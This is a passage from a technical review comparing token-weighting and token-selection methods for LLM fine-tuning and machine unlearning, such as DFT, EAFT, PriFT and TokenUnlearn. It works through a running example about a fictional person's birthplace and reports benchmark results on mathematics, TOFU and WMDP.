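DFT greatly changes which tokens matter. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero for tokens the model finds either very likely or very unlikely. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies the equivalent loss $1-p$, which has the same gradient. Minimising it maximises the expected number of correctly predicted tokens.

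For the model that does not know the fact about Vera Lindqvist, the pushes are:

| Token | p | Ordinary push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1958 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 3.62 | 0.78 |

The share going to "Oslo" and "1958" falls from about 54% to about 4%. This would slow learning a lot. In a toy model with only two possible next words, whose logits are trained directly, raising the correct word's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as long with DFT as with the ordinary loss.

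We therefore expect DFT to improve skills that a model already partly has but to teach it new facts poorly, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues found both. They fine-tuned several models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 1.0% to 6.3%, and DFT raised it to 11.0%.

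They also ran an exploratory test on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. Accuracy was 31.2% before training, 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.1% after DFT. This is only one experiment, but it tests the prediction directly.

After DFT training on mathematics, the tokens that had the lowest probability were mostly words and punctuation such as "the", "let" and commas. Many unlikely tokens in worked solutions therefore seem to be choices of wording, and ignoring them does little harm. In the Lindqvist sentence, however, the unlikely tokens are the facts, and DFT gives these a low weight too.

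Several variants change how fast the weight falls as a token's probability falls. *GFT* (2026) uses the probability as the weight below a threshold and a weight of 1 above it, so tokens that the model predicts fairly well count as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. TALR uses $p^{1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). The version of TALR in *PriFT* also has a minimum weight, so no token is ignored entirely.

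### Masking the unlikely tokens

Selective Token Masking (STM) applies the same preference as a hard selection. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) score every token once with the starting model and mask those with a perplexity above 2.5. A token with probability $p$ has a perplexity of $1/p$, so this removes the loss from every token with a probability below 0.4. In the Lindqvist sentence, STM masks "born", "Oslo" and "1958". In the paper's data, it masked 20% to 24% of tokens.

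The idea came from the observation that models lost fewer of their other abilities when fine-tuned on answers written by a language model than on a dataset's reference answers. The model-written answers also contained fewer low-probability tokens. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the reference solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 under the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 1.16 for the model's own correct solutions.

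Ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP lowered this model's scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7% relative to where they started, and lowered its MBPP score by 2.2%. With STM, the other scores fell by only 0.2% and the MBPP score rose by 3.2%.

The control experiments make this less impressive. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking the most surprising quarter of the tokens eliminated this drop, but masking a random quarter also reduced it to 8.6%, so about three quarters of the protection came from masking some tokens, regardless of which. The masked runs also changed the model very little. Llama's weights changed by 0.55 with STM and by 17.75 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with a learning rate 200 times smaller lowered scores on other tasks by only 1.6% and raised the MBPP score by 1.3%. One regularised run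 scored 2.2% higher on MBPP even though its measured weight change was zero, so a gain of 3.2% is weak evidence that the model learned much. STM seems to preserve abilities largely by keeping the model's weights close to their starting values.

In their privacy experiments, Tyagi and colleagues tested such masking on private values and on harmless coding habits, such as unnecessary brackets, each belonging to one of ten invented users. A model fine-tuned normally displayed the user's habit in 24% of test tasks. Masking the spans to which a public model assigned low probability reduced this to 1.3%, while randomly masking the same number of tokens reduced it to 8.5%.

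### Unsure or confidently wrong

A model can give "Oslo" a probability of 0.02 for two different reasons. It may be uncertain where Lindqvist was born and spread its prediction evenly over fifty towns. Or it may be confident in a wrong answer, giving "Stockholm" 0.95, "Oslo" 0.02 and three other towns 0.01 each. DFT gives "Oslo" a weight of 0.02 in both cases, and STM masks it in both.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use the entropy to tell these cases apart. Their method, EAFT, takes the twenty most likely next tokens and sets the weight to

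$$w_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }20} p_v \log p_v ,$$

where the twenty probabilities form a distribution that adds up to one. The weight is 1 if the model is completely undecided among the twenty and 0 if it is certain of one. "Oslo" therefore gets a weight of 1 from the undecided model and about 0.09 from the one that favours "Stockholm".

Diao and colleagues call a token with both low probability and low entropy a confident conflict. They argue that training on such tokens overwrites knowledge the model relies on elsewhere. The gradient partly supports this. The upward push on "Oslo" is 0.98 for both the undecided and the confident model. The undecided model's downward push is split into tiny amounts across the other towns, but the confident model gets a downward push of 0.95 on "Stockholm" alone, which makes its total gradient on the logits about 40%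 larger. In a pilot experiment, masking tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the loss of general abilities.

For the main comparison, they fine-tuned three instruction-following models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Each cell shows the average scores on three mathematics tests and three general tests, in that order.

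| Model | Before | Ordinary | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT came within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics and lost less general ability on all three models. DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics every time and lost more general ability on two of the three models. So giving unlikely tokens less weight does not reliably protect a model's existing abilities.

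Masking conflicts outright can discard tokens worth learning. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smaller Qwen model's mathematics average fell to 65.6, below where it started. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) makes the same objection to masking and adds that all such rules apply only to the fine-tuning data. In translation fine-tuning, they limit how much the model changes on translation inputs but don't constrain its behavior on other prompts.

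EAFT should be better than DFT at teaching facts about which the model makes no confident prediction, but bad at correcting facts. Diao and colleagues say it is unsuitable for replacing outdated information and also preserves a model's confident errors.

### What a weighted loss aims at

A token weight can also be understood as a change in what the model should predict. Suppose that instead of aiming for the one actual token, training aims for a whole distribution $Q$ over next tokens. The derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit $z_v$ is then $p_v - Q_v$. The derivative of a weighted token loss is $w(p_v - \delta_v)$, where $\delta_v$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. Setting the two equal gives

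$$Q_v = w\,\delta_v + (1-w)\,p_v .$$

Xie and colleagues prove that multiplying a token's loss by any weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that the code treats as a constant gives the same gradient as unweighted training towards a mixture of $w$ parts the data token and $1-w$ parts the model's current prediction. When $w$ is 1, the target is the data token alone, and when $w$ is 0, the target is what the model already predicts, so the token causes no update.

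The target probability for "Oslo" is 1 in ordinary training, but only $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.02$, or about 0.04, in DFT. For "was", the DFT target is 0.84. These targets change after every update, so the probability of "Oslo" can eventually rise above 0.04, but when a fact is new, each target is only slightly higher than the current probability.

The formula also shows that any part of the target not assigned to the data token goes back to the model's own prediction, which contains no information about better alternatives. Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability may mean either that the token is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge it is supposed to learn. Their method fills the remainder with a blend of the model's prediction and a teacher model's. It beat the other methods in all ten combinations of dataset and model they tried, but it again requires a second model.

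Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, describe another limit. A weight of zero or more can change the strength of a token's push towards the data, but not its direction. If fine-tuning teaches the model something harmful, a smaller weight means the model learns less of it, but no such weight directly reverses that learning.

Li, He and colleagues propose correcting the model after fine-tuning. Their method, SCALE, first fine-tunes normally, storing everything learned in a small set of added parameters, and then freezes both these and the original model. It next learns a multiplier for the added parameters' contribution at each token and in each part of the network. A multiplier of 0 removes the contribution, a negative one reverses it and one above 1 amplifies it. They call these contributions learned features, though a single contribution need not correspond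 to any recognisable concept. On mathematics, SCALE averaged 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% for three Qwen models, which was 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points above DFT.

SCALE chooses multipliers that make the model's predictions less spread out, without checking whether those predictions are right. In the simplified two-answer case that Li, He and colleagues analyse, this helps if the model already favours the correct answer and strengthens the error if it doesn't. SCALE can therefore undo some of what fine-tuning taught, but like DFT, it depends on the model already favouring the correct answer.

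### Weights from a frozen model

DFT recalculates its weights as the model changes, which creates a feedback loop. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, so training makes it likelier and increases its weight again. *PriFT*, from June 2026, tracked this on 64 held-out medical examples, dividing their tokens into five groups by starting probability. During DFT training, probabilities rose towards one in the groups that began as likely and fell towards zero in the least likely group.

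The remedy in *PriFT* is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$w_t = p_t^{\text{start}} .$$

The copy scores each token once, before training, which adds about 17% to the computation of a run with two passes over the data. The copy must be the original model, because fine-tuning it first, even on as few as 2,000 examples, produced clearly worse token weights.

Freezing the token weights raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math from 35.9% to 39.7%. The difference was larger when the model had sixteen attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. The original model then solved 64.1% of problems, the ordinary fine-tuned model 55.5%, the DFT model 53.9% and the model trained with frozen token weights 68.6%. DFT made the model more likely to succeed on any one attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all.

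Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, explain the difference mathematically. Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the weights change. DFT then multiplies the model's prediction by the data's distribution in every round, so after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,p_{\text{data}}(v)^k .$$

If the data contains one word 60% of the time and an equally good alternative 40% of the time, and the model starts out undecided, the probability of the more common word reaches about 98% after ten rounds, and the probability of the alternative eventually approaches zero. If the token weights are frozen at their starting values, the target is fixed and proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_{\text{start}}(v)$.

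In both formulas, a fact that the data always states the same way ends up with a probability of 1, as long as its starting probability is above zero. So these methods slow the learning of new facts but don't prevent it. Frozen weights can slow it even more. In the toy model with two possible words, reaching a probability of 0.5 takes 100 times as long with a frozen weight of 0.01, but 19 times as long with DFT, because DFT's weight grows as the model learns.

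*PriFT* acknowledges that probability weights can suppress important tokens in specialised fields and offers a second version, PriFT-mass. This version adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the actual one, and keeps the actual token if the sum is at least 0.5. If the model spreads its prediction evenly over fifty towns, the sum for "Oslo" is 1 and the token keeps its full loss. If the model favours "Stockholm" and the sum is only 0.05, the token is dropped. Like EAFT, PriFT-mass lets the model learn from tokens where its prediction is uncertain. It reached 40.7% on the same mathematics tests.

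Hu and colleagues improve the frozen weights by giving the frozen copy extra information. Their method, SPFT, shows it the final answer $c$ to a mathematics problem before it scores the worked solution. The model in training never sees this hint. By Bayes' rule, the new weight is the old one multiplied by how much the token raises the probability of the right answer:

$$w_t = p_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = p_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{p_{\text{start}}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p_{\text{start}}(c \mid x, y_{<t})} .$$

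Here $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the solution before token $t$. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and uses the probability version of PriFT.

| Study | Model | Before | Ordinary | DFT | PriFT | SPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PriFT* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.0 | 23.5 | 35.9 | 39.7 | |
| *PriFT* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.9 | 23.2 | 36.4 | 36.7 | |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
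| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.7 | 36.4 | 42.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 |

Both frozen methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin in Hu and colleagues' tests, but SPFT beat PriFT on only one of the two models. On the other model, a version that keeps only the tokens with above-average weights within each solution reached 49.7%. Freezing still helped when the copy had the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math reached 32.9% with a frozen copy and 29.8% with a copy that changed with the model.

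Ordinary fine-tuning lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of programming tests from 52.1% to 49.0%, while SPFT raised it to 59.7% when the frozen copy was given a short description of the algorithm as a hint. When the frozen copy was shown the complete reference program instead, the average rose only to 57.7%.

The original model's scores in the table suggest that DFT's advantage depends partly on how researchers sample answers. The model scored 21.0% in *PriFT*, which follows the set-up of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1.0, a fairly random setting. It scored 33.7% in the study by Hu and colleagues, who used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. DFT raised the score by 15 points in the first study and 2 in the second. The studies also used different amounts of training data (100,000 and 10,000 examples), but a model with sharper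 predictions gains more when sampling is random.

SPFT might also help with facts, though Hu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and programming. If the frozen copy were shown that Lindqvist was Norwegian, it would presumably give "Oslo" a much higher weight.

### Whether to favour likely or unlikely tokens

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, and most of the methods above shift the weight towards likely ones. Li, Qiu and colleagues compare the two approaches with a single family of losses:

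$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{push} = p^\alpha(1-p) .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the same gradient as DFT. Larger values favour likely tokens even more. At $\alpha = 10$, the training signal is strongest for tokens with a probability of about 0.91.

They argue that the right choice depends on how well the model already predicts the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average probability of a training token was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical reasoning and 0.01 for puzzles that require reading words drawn with keyboard characters. The table compares average accuracy for the first two tasks and the share of exact answers for the puzzles, both in per cent.

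| Task | Model | Ordinary loss | Loss 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The same Llama model was used in all three tasks, so the task itself must account for the reversal in its results. On the puzzles, favouring likely tokens lowered the similarity between Qwen's answers and the correct words from 44.9 before training to 10.2, while the ordinary loss raised it to 82.5. The ordinary loss also did better when Li, Qiu and colleagues trained models to follow instructions in languages with little training data. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with the ordinary loss and a 14-billion-parameter one did better with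 $1-p$.

The medical results in *PriFT* are also mixed. An older 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 medical questions. Training only on the half of the tokens that were least likely under the frozen model gave 35.7%, while training only on the most likely half gave 30.6%. Training on all tokens, weighted by the frozen model's probability, gave 35.8%. Much of what there is to learn seems to be in the unlikely half, but giving likely tokens more weight did not lower the score.

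Model strength alone does not explain the results of Diao and colleagues. Their 32-billion-parameter model was strong and the task was mathematics, but ordinary fine-tuning gained 22.7 points and DFT only 11.5. Data quality may explain the difference. Their training solutions were all correct and came from a much stronger model, so the unlikely tokens probably included steps that the smaller model could not yet produce. The NuminaMath solutions were less useful, at least to Qwen3-8B-Base, which got worse in both studies after ordinary fine-tuning on them. If the examples are worse than what a model can already do, a rule that ignores their surprising tokens will look better than ordinary fine-tuning.

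Researchers also disagree about confident conflicts, which are tokens with low probability and low entropy. EAFT suppresses them, while RankTuner gives them more weight. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey that covers RankTuner, notes that probability or loss alone can hardly distinguish a difficult reasoning step from noise. Adding entropy shows how firmly the model disagrees with the data, but not whether the data is correct. If the model confidently predicts "Stockholm" where the data has "Oslo", its probabilities and entropy are the same whether "Oslo" is a misprint or a correction.

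## Hiding part of the text to see which predictions depend on it

In unlearning, the model has already learned the facts it should forget, so its confidence doesn't help much in finding them. The model that has learned about Vera Lindqvist gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.90 and the "in" before it 0.95. These probabilities are similar, although predicting "Oslo" requires a fact about her and predicting "in" requires only grammar. Hiding her name separates the two predictions, because the model can still predict "in" but can no longer reliably predict "Oslo".

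Perturbation attribution scores a token by how much its predicted probability changes when the developer hides or alters part of the preceding text. Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, uses these scores to choose which tokens the model should forget. The scoring takes one extra pass through the model being trained and doesn't require a second model.

### The shift in log-probability

TokenUnlearn runs the model on each TOFU question and its answer twice, once as written and once with all the nouns in the question hidden. A language-processing tool finds the nouns. The score of an answer token is the absolute change in its log-probability:

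$$\Delta_t = \left|\log p_t^{\text{original}} - \log p_t^{\text{hidden}}\right| .$$

In the Lindqvist sentence, the name takes the place of the question. With made-up probabilities for the second run, the scores are:

| Token | p, name visible | p, name hidden | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| born | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Oslo | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
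| in | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 1958 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 4.44 |

"Oslo" and "1958" account for 97% of the total shift, but they received only 13% of the push at the start of gradient ascent with equal weights.

The same score can also guide training. In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) hid distant text and gave more weight to the tokens whose probability changed. In their example from a novel, the character Melquíades returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The first piece of the name, "Mel", has a loss of 3.76 if the model can see the earlier chapters and 4.84 if it can't, while the last piece, "ades", is easy to predict either way. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only on the high-scoring tokens raised its result on LongBench, a test of long documents, from 44.4 to 46.5, but lowered MMLU from 63.4 to 60.2. When a frozen copy of the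 original model supplied the short-context predictions, LongBench rose only to 45.1, but MMLU did not fall.

Because of the absolute value, a token that becomes more likely without the name scores as if it depended on the name, even though the model can predict it from general usage. Such tokens are common, at least in long documents. In 10,000 government reports, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that 1.4% of tokens were easy to predict with the full text and became much harder without the distant part, while 25.2% were easy with the full text and became even easier without it. Many of the 25.2% may become only slightly easier, but a signed score would exclude them all.

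The sign also matters once forgetting has begun, because the published algorithm rescores the tokens in every batch with the current model. Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of "Oslo" to 0.03 with the name visible, and the probability with the name hidden is still 0.03. The shift is now zero, so the method selects other tokens. But if the probability with the name visible falls further, to 0.003, the shift rises again to 2.30. The method may then select "Oslo" again, even though the model already gives it a lower probability with the name visible than with it hidden.

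### From scores to weights

Wu and Zhou blend the shift with the entropy of the model's prediction. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1 within each example and combine them as

$$\phi_t = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_t + 0.3\,\bar H_t .$$

Hard selection keeps the top 20% of tokens in each example. Soft weighting uses

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\phi_t/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j/0.5}} .$$

The entropy term is meant to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly, but it also raises the scores of ordinary words where a sentence could continue in many ways. Suppose the entropies in the Lindqvist sentence are 1.5, 2.5, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8. The combined scores are then 0.17, 0.33, 0, 0.58, 0.13 and 0.77. "Born" comes third, almost entirely because of its entropy. The two facts still rank highest, and hard selection keeps only those two with the usual quantile calculation.

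Soft weighting changes much less. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, no token can have more than 7.4 times the weight of another. Here "Oslo" and "1958" receive 58% of the weight but only 28% of the push at the start of gradient ascent, because the model already gives them such high probability.

### Results on TOFU

Wu and Zhou tried both kinds of weights with four forget losses. Besides gradient ascent (GA), they used weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which has less effect on tokens that are already unlikely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), whose effect weakens as a token becomes less likely than it was in the original model. The fourth loss, representation misdirection (RMU), instead disrupts the model's internal activations. All runs also included a term that kept predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

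They made three models forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. The table shows extraction strength, a measure of how readily a model reproduces stored answers word for word, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each cell gives the score on the retain set, where higher is better, followed by the score on the forget set, where lower is better. Before unlearning, these scores were 0.84 and 0.81.

| Forget loss | All tokens | Hard selection | Soft weighting |
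|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.09 |
| WGA | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.07 |
| RMU | 0.30 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.42 / 0.08 |

Hard selection improved both numbers, as well as model utility and forget quality, in all twelve combinations of model and forget loss. Soft weighting did nearly as well, with two exceptions. It lowered model utility from 0.60 to 0.55 with NPO on Llama, and it left slightly more of the forget set extractable (0.115 against 0.107) with WGA on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

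The gains are small where the forget loss already limited collateral damage, as with WGA on Llama. On the smallest model, Phi-1.5, hard selection raised WGA's retain score only from 0.34 to 0.36. A lot of damage also remains. Even the best run on Qwen lowered the retain score from 0.88 to 0.69.

Wu and Zhou don't report a run on a random 20% of tokens, although random selection explained much of the benefit in several fine-tuning studies. Training on fewer tokens could by itself explain the better retention. It seems less likely to explain the stronger forgetting too, so the scores probably help, but we can't say how much without a random-selection run.

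With WGA, selecting 20% of tokens gave the best results on both the retain and forget sets. Selecting 10% left the forgetting incomplete, and selecting 60% gave a retain score of about 0.63 and a forget score of about 0.13. The experiment used Llama according to the paper's text, but Qwen according to the figure's caption. For either model, a forget score of 0.13 is no better than the score from training on every token.

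Adding tokens weakened the forgetting, which is odd because the tokens already selected keep their weight of 1. The cause might be the optimiser's rescaling, or code that averages the loss over the selected tokens. The entropy weight mattered less, with the retain score staying between 0.65 and 0.69 for weights from 10% to 60%. Wu and Zhou did not test a weight of zero, so it is unclear whether the entropy helps at all. They also tuned these settings on TOFU, which probably inflates the TOFU results a little.

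### Results on WMDP

Wu and Zhou hid noun phrases in WMDP's running text. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions, where lower is better, and then on MMLU, where higher is better. Before unlearning, Llama scored 64.1 on the biology questions and 57.9 on MMLU, and Qwen scored 75.9 and 66.3.

| Model | Forget loss | All tokens | Hard selection | Soft weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
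| Llama 2 7B | GA | 42.2 / 51.6 | 42.1 / 52.3 | 43.3 / 52.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | WGA | 38.4 / 53.2 | 36.5 / 53.8 | 35.3 / 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | NPO | 34.7 / 54.8 | 32.8 / 56.9 | 33.7 / 55.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | RMU | 36.3 / 50.3 | 35.6 / 54.1 | 36.5 / 52.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | GA | 49.3 / 56.2 | 47.2 / 58.6 | 46.4 / 58.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | WGA | 43.1 / 58.2 | 41.5 / 60.4 | 42.2 / 59.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | NPO | 42.6 / 57.1 | 40.8 / 61.6 | 41.5 / 61.8 |
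| Qwen 3 8B | RMU | 42.4 / 57.5 | 42.0 / 62.3 | 42.6 / 60.4 |

Hard selection lowered the biology score by an average of 1.3 points more than training on all tokens. With 1,273 questions, a single score has a standard error of about that size. All eight differences favor hard selection, so the effect may be real, but it is small. Soft weighting made forgetting slightly worse in three of the eight cases, most clearly with gradient ascent on Llama, where the score rose from 42.2% to 43.3%.

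The benefit to general knowledge is larger, with hard selection keeping an average of 2.6 more points on MMLU. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered the score by up to 4.5 points more than training on all tokens. Gradient ascent with hard selection brought Llama to 23.2%, but differences below 25% mean little because guessing gives that score.

The smaller gains in forgetting are unsurprising. A TOFU question names one author, and hiding that name removes the main cue. Nouns make up much of a biology paper, so hiding them all removes the topic along with any particular fact.

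### The signal-to-noise theorem

Wu and Zhou also give a mathematical argument for selection. They suppose that changing the model's parameters along certain directions, together called $U$, removes the targeted knowledge, and that changing them in any other direction does harm. For an update $\hat g$, the signal is the squared length of its part inside $U$, and the noise is the squared length of the rest. They conclude that if $K$ of a text's $T$ tokens are critical, selecting exactly those tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows like $T/K$, which is about three for the Lindqvist sentence.

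The conclusion rests on the definition of a critical token. The expected gradient $g_t$ of a critical token lies entirely inside $U$, and that of every other token lies entirely outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] \in U \ \text{ for critical tokens}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_t] \in U^{\perp} \ \text{ for all others}.$$

If the gradients separate like this, the other tokens cannot contribute to forgetting on average, and leaving them out can only help. But that separation is most of what needs to be shown. All tokens share the same parameters, so training on some can strongly affect others, as Yang and colleagues found. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) also assumes a separation, but defines it by retain conflict, the unavoidable harm to the retain set from making a token unlikely.

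Another gap in the proof is that it treats the ratio of two upper bounds on the noise, one with selection and one without, as the ratio of the noises themselves. The noise from ordinary tokens could be far below its bound, for instance if their gradients partly cancel out, and selection would then help much less.

The theory also requires the attribution score to identify the tokens with a strong signal. Wu and Zhou sketch an argument that a token's average shift is proportional to the part of its gradient inside $U$. This proportionality cannot hold in general for a well-known fact, because a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. In the knowing model, "Oslo" has a shift of 3.40 and a push of 0.10, while "born" has a shift of 0.18 and a push of 0.70. The shift identifies the right token here, but a large shift doesn't imply a large gradient.

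### What the score measures and what it misses

The shift measures how much a prediction depends on a cue in the text. Wu and Zhou describe it as comparing the model's predictions with and without access to the forget set, but both runs use the same parameters, which still contain the fact. Hiding the name only removes the cue the model uses to retrieve it.

A token can also get a high score because the model copies it from the question, which takes no knowledge of the fact. If the answer repeats a name from the question, hiding the name there makes the copy very hard to predict. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reprints a TOFU question that asks what genre the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is best known for. The answer repeats his full name before it gets to French literature. With the nouns in the question hidden, "Basil" should show a large shift.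 But the name is visible again in the answer by the time the model reaches "French", so the shift there may be small. The score could then direct the forget loss at the copied name and miss the fact.

In other cases the remaining words reveal the fact. Suppose the text calls Lindqvist a Norwegian writer. "Norwegian" is an adjective, so it stays visible when nouns are hidden, and the model might still give "Oslo" a probability of 0.40. The shift for "Oslo" would then drop from 3.40 to 0.81. The later pieces of a long name have the same problem, because the first pieces often determine them.

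Wu and Zhou acknowledge that hiding nouns works less well when the text expresses a fact through pronouns or implicit references. The question "Did she ever marry?" has no noun to hide, so every shift is zero and the ranking of tokens depends only on entropy.

Hiding words also produces text unlike anything in normal training, so some of the shift in predictions may come simply from the sentence being damaged. That could raise the scores of fluency tokens too, especially on WMDP, where the method hides so much of the text.

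Even without these problems, a cut-off at 20% would be somewhat arbitrary, because most tokens seem to depend on earlier text a little and a few depend on it a lot. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the visible context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings.

### Altering the cue instead of hiding it

One way to avoid damaged inputs is to replace the cue with a real alternative. Cai, Ye and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about photographs in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026). They replaced the photo of the person to be forgotten with photos of nine unrelated people, averaged the model's predictions, and used the average as a target for unlearning. For the answer "Copenhagen", the predictions for the pieces "C" and "open" changed, while "hagen"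 stayed predictable from the pieces before it. A text version could replace "Vera Lindqvist" with the names of other people.

Wang, Jing and colleagues add random noise instead. Their method, PERMU, finds the input tokens to which the model is most sensitive and disturbs the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) of the top 40%. It then compares the model's two predictions for the next token, $p$ from the clean text and $p'$ from the noisy text, and trains the model towards

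$$p'(v) - 0.1\,p(v) .$$

TokenUnlearn scores only the token that actually comes next, while PERMU compares the whole distribution over next tokens. PERMU can therefore also suppress other ways of stating the same answer, and it gives the model something to predict instead. The formula as written can produce negative target probabilities. If the noisy probability of "Oslo" were 0.03, its target would be 0.03 − 0.09, or −0.06. The paper also describes adjusting logits, which can be negative.

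In the TOFU test with ten authors to forget, PERMU lowered the average probability of the right answers to 39.0%, compared with 78.7% for the best competing method and 14.6% for a model never trained on those authors. On reworded questions, the figures were 31.6% for PERMU and 53.4% for the best competing method. On WMDP, with only 50 biology samples to forget, PERMU had almost no advantage (31.8% against 32.2%).

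The sensitivity score sensibly favours words that name the subject of a question, which scored between 1.9 and 2.6 times as high as other words on average. But choosing which tokens to disturb hardly affects the result. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding noise to 40% of the tokens lowered the probability of the right answers to 30.6%. Adding it to every token lowered the probability to 27.8%, with model utility one point lower. Finding the sensitive tokens is also the slow part. A training step took 156 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for a version that disturbs already labelled subject words and forgets roughly as well. Wang, Jing and colleagues could not use that version on WMDP, where the subjects are scattered through long documents.

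The idea of testing words by changing the input is older than unlearning in language models. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Train No Evil*, used it to train BERT to recognise whether a review is positive or negative. They built each review up one word at a time and compared a classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$ on the full text $s$ with its confidence on the partial text $s'$ after adding word $w_i$:

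$$S(w_i) = P(y \mid s) - P(y \mid s'\,w_i) .$$

If the score was below 0.05, the word had brought confidence on the partial text close to that on the full text, so they counted it as important and removed it before testing the next one. They then hid important words in a larger set of reviews and trained BERT to fill them in. This scored about one point higher than hiding random words in all four combinations of task and training text, for example 89.5% against 88.4% on film reviews. This early study included a random control, which TokenUnlearn lacks.

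### Estimating what a training token taught

Perturbation attribution shows which predictions depend on a cue, but it doesn't show which training tokens gave the model the fact. Influence functions address that second question. They estimate how a model's later output would change if a text were added to its training data. (Token Cleaning's "influence" score is different, since Pang and colleagues use the word for the change in a token's own loss between two models.)

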